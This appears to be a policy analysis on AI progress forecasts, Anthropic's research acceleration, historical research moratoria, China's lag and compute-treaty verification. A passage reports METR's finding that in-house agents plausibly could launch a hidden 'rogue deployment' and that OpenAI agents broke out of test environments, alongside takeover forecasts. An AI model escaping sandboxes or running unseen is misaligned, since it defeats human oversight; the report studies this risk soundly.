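The low speed-ups come from an earlier METR study, which found that programmers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thought these figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Even the lowest figure delays the forecast date by only two years, since a small improvement that keeps doubling soon becomes large. The bigger risk to the forecast is that the doubling stops.

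The project's views have also changed quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. By November it thought that, if METR was right, AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. A forecast that changes this much in three months is hard to plan around, although the forecasters were responding to new evidence.

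### Time horizons and capability scores

Forecasters who expect rapid progress often cite METR's time horizons. METR tests AI models on tasks that people have also attempted, and measures each task's difficulty by how long it takes people. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds on half of its attempts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every four months.

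That trend has already surprised the expert panel. In its spring survey, experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model. The median expert expected 80% success on eight-hour tasks in 2030. If the task length doubled every four months from that model's figure, it would reach eight hours in about October 2026.

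The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but if the human times are consistently too high or too low, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

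Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive than it looks, but recent models are well past 30 minutes.

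The tests also have a ceiling. Once a model completes nearly all the tasks, METR can tell that its horizon is long but not how long. In November, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. That same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities were getting harder to measure.

Another measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many tests into one score. The AI Futures Project put the best score at 161 in August 2026, rising by 15 points a year. The writer Ramez Naam says in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that five points have corresponded to about one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. That implies about three doublings a year, which matches METR's doubling time of four months. Both measures rely mostly on tasks that a computer can mark, so their agreement is weaker confirmation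 than it seems.

### Inside the companies

Naam thinks these charts badly overstate what AI can do in real work. Using figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own research, he estimates that OpenAI's models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's only on tasks of about 9 minutes. Extrapolating from the capability index would put OpenAI's figure at nearly nine hours, 33 times as long.

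Part of that gap comes from how the two sides measure a task. METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who already knows the code might finish up to ten times faster. A ten-hour task on METR's scale could therefore be a one-hour task at OpenAI. That would still leave a more than threefold gap.

The required success rate makes an even bigger difference. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. So the same agents might have a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success, or more than an hour at about 50%. A 50% success rate may be enough for a company that can easily check the work and try again, but leaving AI unsupervised will require much more than 80%.

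OpenAI's figures have also risen quickly. In March its agents had completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Their success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35% over the same seven months. But their success was uneven, at 79% for monitoring training runs and only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI says people are still central to its research. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) adds that more research activity does not by itself prove faster scientific progress.

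### Whether AI has doubled the speed of research

In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators.

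METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the conclusions at length. As of October, METR thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months.

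This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, but it falls slightly short of showing that AI has doubled the pace. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If research is going twice as fast, that means AI alone has made it about 1.8 times as fast. Other causes also played a large part in late 2025, so AI's effect has been this strong for less than a year.

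Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons are plausible, but legislators are left to rely on METR's judgment.

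Naam also objects that much of Anthropic's visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, which can be easier than advancing the frontier. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Both could be right if the extra money went on staff, data or experiments.

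Employees' own estimates are much higher. Those using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These estimates came partly from informal Slack polls, and METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. But a 12-fold gain for staff could be compatible with a twofold gain in progress. If staff work took 55% of the time needed to improve a model and waiting for experiments took the rest, the overall speed would only double.

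Full automation would also require judgment about which research is worth doing. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers found useful. But the AI Futures Project cites preliminary results in which a Claude model matched human experts at judging research ideas whose results could be checked. Probably the most important open question about the 2027 forecasts is whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to other tasks.

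### How near a catastrophe could be

There is less evidence on the chance of catastrophe than on when general AI will arrive, and forecasts of general AI are a poor substitute. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about the next five years only. The experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill at cyberattacks, would lead to a catastrophe by late 2030. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of doing so.

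These numbers are higher than the 3% chance of extinction by 2100 that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament, largely because the definition of catastrophe was broader. Losses above $100 billion were enough to count, and Hurricane Katrina did more damage than that. The numbers may also be too high. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but it is unclear how many of the experts believe anything close to it.

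METR assessed the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and found that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge (*Progress Report*, 2026). Such a deployment would be far from a catastrophe, but it would be a step towards losing control. OpenAI's agents did break out of their test environments in the summer of 2026.

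METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from automated research by the company's July models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for such research.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project said in November that he was very worried humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thought AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. The blogger thezvi considers losing control in 2027 unlikely but a realistic possibility. An OpenAI employee complained that some people use "no longer in control" to mean human extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence, so these forecasts need a clear definition at least as much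 as forecasts of AGI do.

### What the public and politicians expect

The public expects AI to progress more slowly than specialists do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median member of the public expected AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks in 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. People without a technical background may have had little idea what that question meant, but the public also gave a lower answer than experts when asked how important AI would be by 2040. On a ten-point scale, where 7 is the technology of a decade and 8 the technology of a century, the public averaged 7.25 and the experts 8.06. The public's average had risen by only 0.07 in nine months.

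Thinking that AI is further off has not made the public like it more. Only 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of the experts. Perceived distance may help explain why voters have not made frontier research an urgent issue, but not by making them indifferent to AI.

The best evidence of when legislators expect powerful AI would be a survey asking them. Their public statements are weaker evidence, since politicians choose reasons that sound good, but those reasons have changed. In 2024, opponents of California's SB 1047 said there was little evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. In September 2026, Speaker Johnson argued that a moratorium would let China get ahead. Someone who thought powerful AI was 25 years away would have little reason to worry about losing a lead during a short pause, unless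 they were thinking mainly of ordinary commercial products.

The belief that the danger is distant therefore explains inaction up to about 2024 better than it explains inaction in late 2026. A legislator can still sincerely believe that the danger is remote and cite the panel's date of 2050, but that date is for AI that outperforms professionals in every desk job. A law on frontier research would have to deal with systems that might be dangerous well before then. METR's findings on Anthropic were less than a month old at the start of December, so it is too early to tell whether they have changed any votes.

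## Whether restricted research moves

Speaker Johnson's case against a moratorium depends on China doing whatever frontier research the United States restricts. No country has capped frontier training, so nobody can test this directly. But governments and scientists have restricted other kinds of research, and AI companies have threatened to leave places whose rules they disliked. There is also some evidence of how much Chinese developers depend on American models.

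### Embryonic stem cells

On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on human embryonic stem cells only if it used cell lines that scientists had already grown from embryos. State and private money could still pay for work on new lines. Most of the existing lines were contaminated with mouse cells, so few had much value for treating patients. A laboratory that used federal money had to keep any work on new lines physically separate from its federally funded work.

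Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, took 16 important stem cell papers from before the policy and counted how many later papers from the United States and elsewhere cited them each year. They did the same for RNA interference, a technique for switching off genes. Both fields had begun growing quickly in the United States in 1998, but the policy affected only stem cell research. If American work fell behind foreign work in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the policy was probably the cause.

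By this measure, American stem cell research was about 59% below its expected level in 2002 and 2003 and 29% below it from 2004 to 2007, though the gap was no longer statistically significant in 2007 alone. A large drop had already appeared in 2001, too early for a policy announced in August to have caused much of it. The three economists attribute the 2001 drop to uncertainty after Bush's election, so the expectation of a restriction may have reduced research nearly as much as the restriction itself.

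Richer universities recovered first. The top 25 American universities almost fully recovered after 2003, but other institutions recovered only partly. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign co-authors fell in 2001 but not afterwards, which suggests that some scientists got around the policy by working with colleagues abroad.

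By contrast, *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010 and found no significant overall effect on American research. The American share was 34%, the same as in RNA interference. The two studies are compatible, because only 42 of those papers appeared in the first five years after the field's founding paper of November 1998, so even a severe early drop would hardly affect the total. American research probably suffered for a few years and then caught up.

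Neither study shows how much research moved abroad. Vakili and colleagues find that countries with permissive laws produced 54% of embryonic stem cell papers but only 43% of papers on other stem cells. Countries with restrictive laws, such as Germany and Japan, together produced 11% of the embryonic stem cell papers and 28% of the others. Displacement could explain this pattern, but so could a drop in research in the restrictive countries, which would raise other countries' shares even if no work moved.

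Countries' shares of papers alone can't show whether research moved. Suppose that without restrictions the world would have produced 100 papers, split as in other stem cell research: 29 from the United States, 43 from permissive countries and 28 from restrictive ones. If the restrictive countries write only 9 and the others write no more than before, the restrictive share falls to 11%, the permissive share rises to 53% and the American share rises to 36%. These are almost exactly the real shares, although no research moved in this example. The real shares would also fit a world in which other countries had replaced every missing paper.

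Some evidence suggests that restricted research moves abroad. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, looked separately at the creation of new cell lines, the work the policy targeted. According to Vakili and colleagues, they found that the United States lost ground in this work while permissive countries gained. Scientists in China, India and Brazil also told another researcher that American reluctance had given them an opening. But Furman and colleagues found no statistically significant change in worldwide stem cell research relative to RNA interference, so any foreign boom was too small for their method to detect.

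Few scientists seem to have emigrated. Roger Pedersen, a prominent stem cell researcher, left San Francisco for Cambridge in 2001. Oliver Brüstle, who worked under much stricter German law, said he thought about taking his work elsewhere "every day" (Russo 2005, *Follow the Money*), but he stayed in Bonn.

The case is a poor guide to a cap on AI training in one important respect, because Bush withdrew public money from work that remained legal, and other funders stepped in. Frontier AI companies already pay for their own research, so the equivalent policy would barely affect them. German law is a closer match because it prohibited scientists from creating new stem cell lines, and research in restrictive countries fell much further.

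### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974, scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that the experiments might make bacteria resistant to antibiotics or able to spread cancer-causing viruses. The moratorium lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety rules.

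Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, writes that the recombinant DNA moratorium was "universally observed". He had organised it, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* agrees. The physician Robert Cook-Deegan, who examined the episode for a federal bioethics commission, also found no known violation in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*. As far as anyone knows, none of the forbidden research moved elsewhere, even though no law required anyone to stop.

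Scientists gave up relatively little under the moratorium. It covered a few kinds of experiment and was meant to last only until the conference, and there were no products on sale to protect. Many who complied with it also thought that the danger might be real and that a breach could bring harsher rules from Congress.

Foreign scientists were still suspicious. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes the Swiss molecular biologist Charles Weissmann, who had heard a colleague say that the Americans were setting up "a closed shop". On this view, the Americans had obtained the first results and now wanted to keep everyone else out. Europe's molecular biologists responded by helping to write the rules and pressing for similar ones on both sides of the Atlantic, so that neither side would gain an advantage. Critics made much the same "closed shop" complaint about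 Anthropic in 2026.

An earlier and less famous pause shows how a rival can benefit. In the winter of 1971, Berg stopped his own laboratory from putting DNA from a monkey tumour virus into bacteria. His student Janet Mertz had found an easy way to join pieces of DNA and could have been the first person to clone a gene, but she gave up the project. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts how this gave an opportunity to Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall from Berg. Boyer and Cohen cloned genes in bacteria in 1973 and became the technology's legal inventors.

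Berg's restraint lost his laboratory the discovery but reduced the danger he was worried about. Boyer and Cohen used no tumour virus, although their work with antibiotic resistance raised concerns of its own. If an AI company paused, its rivals would be unlikely to take a similarly safer route, since the training that makes a model more useful often also makes it more dangerous.

### What happened when the rules lasted

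Scientists were more willing to look for ways round the rules that followed the moratorium. In 1978 the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert took a team to England to try to make human insulin in bacteria. The Harvard Crimson's *Sorry It Sort of Leaked* (1978) reported that he could do the experiment only in Britain, because the rules there were less stringent. Gilbert's account, in DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA*, gives more emphasis to access to a high-security laboratory. He worked for a month at Porton Down, Britain's germ warfare establishment, where staff showered on the way in and out and had gas masks ready. The experiment did move abroad because of American rules, but to a laboratory with very strict precautions.

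The trip failed, partly because of contaminated samples. A rival team working with the young company Genentech succeeded that summer by building the insulin gene from chemicals, which the American rules restricted much less than copying a human gene. The successful work therefore used a less restricted method and stayed in the country. Limits on computing power for AI training could similarly lead developers to use methods that need less of it.

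There was also some concealment. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, misunderstood the approval process and cloned the rat insulin gene using a carrier molecule that the government had not yet certified. After learning of the mistake, they destroyed the clones and repeated the work with a certified carrier, but did not mention the episode when they announced their success that May. A journalist revealed it in September. The uncertified carrier later turned out to be the safer of the two.

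In 1980 the physician Martin Cline deliberately broke American rules that applied to him wherever he worked, by putting recombinant DNA into one patient in Israel and another in Italy. He lost several grants and resigned as head of his department in Los Angeles.

The longest-lasting case in Cook-Deegan's review is in vitro fertilisation. From 1980 the US government had no working process for approving grants for this research, so federal funding effectively stopped. The work continued at private centres, funded by patients' fees and donations. Congress's technology office concluded in 1988 that the government had given up its most direct means of influencing the field. Nobody measured how much research moved, but this is probably the clearest example of a restriction moving research to places with less supervision, which in this case were also in the US.

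Cook-Deegan compares the moratorium to a race under a caution flag. Drivers will hold their positions for a few laps, but putting "a permanent governor on the engine" would be quite another matter. Berg himself doubted that the Asilomar approach would work for later controversies, partly because economic self-interest played a larger role in them. Economic self-interest also plays a far larger role in frontier AI than it did in the biology of 1974.

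### Gain-of-function research

Research that makes viruses more dangerous poses an obvious catastrophic risk, but there is little evidence on whether restricting it moves it elsewhere. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It also asked privately funded researchers to stop. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) halted 21 projects and later exempted about half of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government began reviewing such projects individually.

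No study seems to have established how much of this work moved abroad. The pause cannot explain why coronavirus research was done at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, though people sometimes cite it as an example of displacement. The NIH grant that supported the research, through an American nonprofit, began in mid-2014, months before the pause. People also dispute whether the NIH should have stopped the work under the new policy, but that dispute concerns enforcement more than displacement.

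There were so few projects that one foreign laboratory could have replaced much of the halted work. But the work offered little profit, and governments paid for most of it. A pause on frontier AI would affect companies with billions of dollars in revenue, and their competitors would have a strong incentive to continue.

### A comparison of scale from climate policy

Economists have measured displacement much more thoroughly for carbon emissions. When a country makes its factories pay to pollute, some production may move to countries that don't. The rise in foreign emissions, as a share of the cut at home, is called carbon leakage. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion reviewed 25 studies in 2014 and found that most estimates fell between 5% and 25%, with an overall average of 14%.

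Most of those estimates came from simulations. Studies of what happened after the EU introduced its carbon market in 2005 have generally found little or no leakage. These findings offer limited reassurance, because permits were cheap for years and the EU gave many of them free to the industries most likely to leave.

If AI research responded to restrictions as carbon emissions do in the average simulation, cutting domestic research by 100 units would increase foreign research by 14. The foreign work would have to be about seven times as dangerous as the domestic work before the restriction did more harm than good. But there is no particular reason to expect the same figure for AI. An AI developer or an army could gain a great deal from being the first to build a system, whereas a steelmaker gains nothing from being the first to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide.

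One cause of carbon leakage does have a close parallel in AI. When some countries burn less oil, the price falls and others burn more. Similarly, if American companies stopped buying chips for large training runs, chips would become cheaper and easier to get for everyone else. Export controls could keep many of the chips out of China, but developers in other countries would benefit.

### Threats to leave

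AI companies have threatened to leave more often than they have left. In May 2023, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI opened an office in Dublin and in 2025 signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. Abiri cites Reuters' report of Altman's threat as evidence of how companies argue against regulation.

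The threat may have been serious despite the retraction. The EU was still negotiating the law, and OpenAI was lobbying to keep general-purpose models like its own out of the strictest category. The final version was easier for OpenAI to accept. Because a threat to leave can succeed without being carried out, such threats are better evidence of bargaining than of research moving elsewhere.

Companies have often delayed products in Europe instead. Google's chatbot Bard arrived there in July 2023, almost four months after its American launch, because Ireland's privacy regulator had questions. Apple's AI features reached European iPhones about five months late, which Apple blamed on competition law. Meta's assistant arrived about 18 months late, largely because of a dispute over training on Europeans' posts. Each company continued its research elsewhere in the meantime. None of these delays resulted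 from a limit on research, so they show only that a large company will withhold a product for a while rather than give up the market.

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave, and in October it reached an agreement with the state's attorney general and stayed. Companies sometimes leave California. Elon Musk said in 2024 that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X to Texas, though he gave a law about schoolchildren as the final reason.

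No frontier developer appears to have left California over SB 53, the state's 2025 safety law. That is some evidence against predictions that state regulation would drive the industry away. However, the law has been in force for less than a year, and it gives developers little reason to leave because it mostly requires disclosure. It also doesn't exempt developers based in other states, so a company that moved to Texas and kept doing business in California would pay for the move and probably still have to comply.

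### Rules that follow the sale

Laws that apply to what a company sells in a market are much harder to escape by moving than laws that apply to research done in a particular place. The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters or trained the model. Similarly, a car sold in Europe has to meet European safety standards whether it was built in Bavaria or Korea.

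Suppose, using invented figures, that a cap on training would cost a developer $3 billion a year in lost profit, and that moving its research abroad would cost $1 billion a year. If the cap applies only to training inside the country, the developer saves $2 billion a year by moving. If the country also bans the sale of any model that exceeded the cap, wherever it was trained, the developer would lose its sales there as well. If those sales earn it $10 billion a year, moving would cost $11 billion a year to avoid a $3 billion loss, so the developer would stay and comply.

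Whether such a rule works depends on the size of the market. The United States or the EU could probably get most Western developers to comply, but a small country that tried might lose access to the best models. A developer could also leave a large market if the cap cost it more than its sales there.

The rules that Cline broke applied to his experiment even though he went abroad, for different reasons. The DNA guidelines covered it because he used molecules made with federal research money. The rules protecting patients covered it because his university had agreed to follow them in every study, whether or not the study had federal funding or took place in the United States. A law on frontier research could likewise reach a company abroad by applying to its staff, its American investors or its use of American chips.

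In September 2026, Representative Casar was preparing a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders that would go further than a place-based rule or a sales rule alone. According to MeriTalk, it would permanently ban developing and deploying superintelligent AI, in addition to the pause Casar had called for. A ban on deployment could keep a foreign system off the American market even if Congress could not stop its development.

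Sales rules have weaknesses that matter especially for catastrophic risk. A company might never sell its most dangerous model and use it only to do research or trade shares. Someone who publishes a model's weights for free doesn't need customers. Sales rules also do little about armies, which don't need customers either, or about foreign rivals with enough customers at home.

### How closely China follows

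The argument about China is that rivals would carry on the research if others restricted it, so it depends on how far behind Chinese developers are and whether they could continue alone. In January 2026, Epoch AI, the research group that produces the capabilities index, estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. In October 2025, the group had estimated that the best models with downloadable weights were about three months behind the best models of any kind. The two figures are not directly comparable, because some of the downloadable models were American.

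Both estimates predate the models released in the second half of 2026, so they only roughly indicate the current gap. They also rely on public tests, which developers can train for, and on released models. If American companies withhold better models for longer than Chinese companies do, the real lag is greater than estimated.

If Chinese developers are seven months behind and could keep up their pace without new American models to learn from, the United States would still be just ahead after a six-month pause, but not after a year-long one. Chinese developers can learn from American models by copying either their outputs or the ideas behind them.

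In September 2024, OpenAI previewed its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI hid most of the model's reasoning and did not publish the method. Just over four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1. Knowing that the approach worked must have helped DeepSeek, but it did more than copy. It published its own method and showed that a model could learn to reason through trial and reward, without first being trained on worked examples of reasoning.

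### What distillation contributes

Casar's claim that an American pause would slow China too rests on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, and said that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

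Anthropic had an interest in making the accusation, since it wants stricter controls on China and has a business to protect. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much the Chinese models improved. But if MiniMax did switch to a new model within a day, it evidently valued outputs from new American models.

DeepSeek's own paper on R1 gives a better idea of what distillation can do. The company's researchers trained two versions of a mid-sized Alibaba model. One learned by trial and reward and solved 47% of the problems on a difficult mathematics exam. The other trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1, and solved 72.6%, still short of R1's own 79.8%. Copying the stronger model was cheaper than learning independently and worked much better. The researchers wrote that going beyond the current limits might still require stronger base models and more training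 by trial and reward.

In that experiment, DeepSeek's researchers were copying their own company's model and had full access to its reasoning, while an outsider sending questions to Claude has less access. The result still supports part of Casar's claim. If American companies stopped producing better models, Chinese developers would lose a cheap way to close the gap, and the ones that relied on it most would slow down. On Epoch AI's average, the slowdown would begin about seven months into a pause, once they had matched the existing American models. Chinese developers would probably not stop, because R1 shows that at least one of them can make progress without a stronger model to copy.

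### How much chips hold China back

Chinese developers say that computing power limits them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In December 2025 the company's researchers wrote that their latest model had less world knowledge than the leading American ones because they had trained it with less computing power. A month later Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's work on its Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. These people have some reason to play down their prospects while Washington is deciding what to sell them, but the admissions also embarrass companies trying to attract customers.

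Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15%, a fivefold difference. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year, according to the Google DeepMind report cited earlier. If computing power were all that mattered, a fivefold disadvantage would put China about 18 months behind. The estimated lag was less than half that. Copying could partly explain the shorter lag, and so could American companies' use of much of their computing power to serve customers. Some Chinese researchers may also be very good at working with less computing power.

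A restricted AI company would find it harder to relocate quickly than biologists did in the 1970s, when Gilbert could fly to England with most of a laboratory in his luggage. Frontier AI needs data centres, which can't be moved that way and take a year or more to build. This is less of an obstacle than it used to be, because a company with data centres abroad can send them its model over the internet. OpenAI announced data centre projects in the United Arab Emirates, Norway and Britain in 2025.

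The same need for data centres limits how fast China could replace American research, so anyone who favours an American pause should care a great deal about chip exports. Selling Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese developers during a pause would help them make up for the American models they could no longer copy, and the pause would gain less time.

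## Whether a restriction could be enforced

If the United States and China both limited frontier training and each could tell whether the other was complying, most of the worry about research moving abroad would disappear. Anyone proposing such a limit therefore has to explain how inspectors would check compliance and how long the checks would keep working.

### Koonin's three problems

Steven Koonin, a fellow at the Hoover Institution, doubts that a restriction could last. He accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their own borders, but he sees three obstacles to restraining its development worldwide.

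A restriction on AI would be hard to verify because AI leaves little for an inspector to find. Like McGinnis, Koonin contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which take large facilities to build. Other countries can also detect nuclear tests with seismometers and air samples. Biological weapons are harder to spot, but DNA suppliers can flag orders for dangerous sequences, and a country planning an attack might vaccinate its own people first, which others could notice. Koonin thinks AI is even harder to spot. From outside, a rented computing cluster looks the same whether it is training a language model or forecasting the weather. The methods are public, and anyone who has a finished model can copy it in seconds.

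Out of self-interest, countries tend to keep agreements only while they give up little by doing so. Koonin points to climate treaties, which governments have signed and then quietly failed to meet. He expects AI agreements to fare worse because AI also brings military power. He thinks democracies would comply publicly while authoritarian states could cheat in secret, so a treaty would mostly restrain the countries he trusts more.

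The beneficial-applications problem, described earlier, is that doctors, farmers and others who gain from AI would gradually weaken any limit on it. Koonin doesn't expect public anger about AI to offset their influence. He thinks people object to how companies and police use AI and to the energy it consumes, not to American leadership in developing it.

The self-interest problem depends heavily on the verification problem, because cheating is much less attractive if inspectors would probably discover it. Koonin's example of hidden training is a model with 70 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards. A frontier model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use up to 70 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 50,000 American homes. Koonin is right that outsiders can't easily tell what a data center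 this large is being used for, but his claim that there is "no facility to inspect" goes too far.

### A limit that inspectors could check

The most detailed plan for checking compliance with a limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to enforce such a treaty. Barnett also helped write the draft treaty, so the two papers are not independent support for the idea.

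The plan has four main parts:

- **A compute threshold.** The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.
- **Monitored data centres.** Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 H100s provide, about $500,000 worth, outside a monitored site.
- **Chip tracking.** A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow new ones from the factory. They would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and informants.
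- **Limits on research.** Governments would forbid work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or that makes the other rules harder to check.

People could keep using existing models, but the ban on training is very strict. Its computing threshold is a tenth of the EU AI Act's and a hundredth of California's, and training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as much computing as the ban allows. Scher and colleagues set the threshold low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model.

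The limits on training and on chips work together, because someone with a small unmonitored cluster could break the training limit only very slowly. If an H100 performs about 500 trillion useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations.

Finding existing chips would be harder than tracking new ones. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, according to Barnett, but smuggled chips leave no reliable records and armies may refuse to let inspectors in. Even a government with no secret chips would have to convince its rival that it had none. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. That is encouraging, but those inspectors mostly counted missiles and warheads, which are harder to repurpose than chips.

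Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. Researchers are working on devices to distinguish training from ordinary use, but Barnett says these must advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by governments. Until then, inspectors would need regular access to the chips. As a last resort, countries could switch their chips off and let rivals confirm it. This would be fairly convincing but would deprive everyone of the AI they already had.

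A limit inside one country would need a much simpler enforcement system. The American government could inspect data centres and question employees under oath. It could also make cloud companies identify their largest customers, as California's SB 1047 would have done. Koonin agrees that domestic oversight can make companies accountable, and objects only that it cannot restrain the rest of the world. The difficulty of verification therefore explains the lack of a treaty better than it explains the lack of any national limit.

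### Why finished models are harder to control

Both papers focus on training because running a finished model takes far less hardware. A model trained on 100,000 chips may run on a cluster of only a few. To enforce a ban on training, inspectors have to watch very large data centres, but to stop people from running a dangerous model, they would have to watch everyone with a small cluster and perhaps read what people were asking the model to do.

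Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because even a company that deleted every copy would struggle to prove it to a foreign government. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive, and developers save many copies during training and spread them over many chips. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

A limit is therefore much easier to enforce if it takes effect before anyone trains a dangerous model, which makes the evidence dilemma worse.

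It may already be late for this approach. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to develop a more dangerous successor. METR found that AI has sped up Anthropic's research, which suggests that the best models are approaching that point, if they haven't already reached it. Once models reach it, governments would have to monitor their use as well as the training of new ones.

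### How better algorithms erode a threshold

A compute threshold limits capability only indirectly, because algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues and the Google DeepMind report both use the estimate that the computing needed for a given result falls threefold each year. Barnett cites published estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold.

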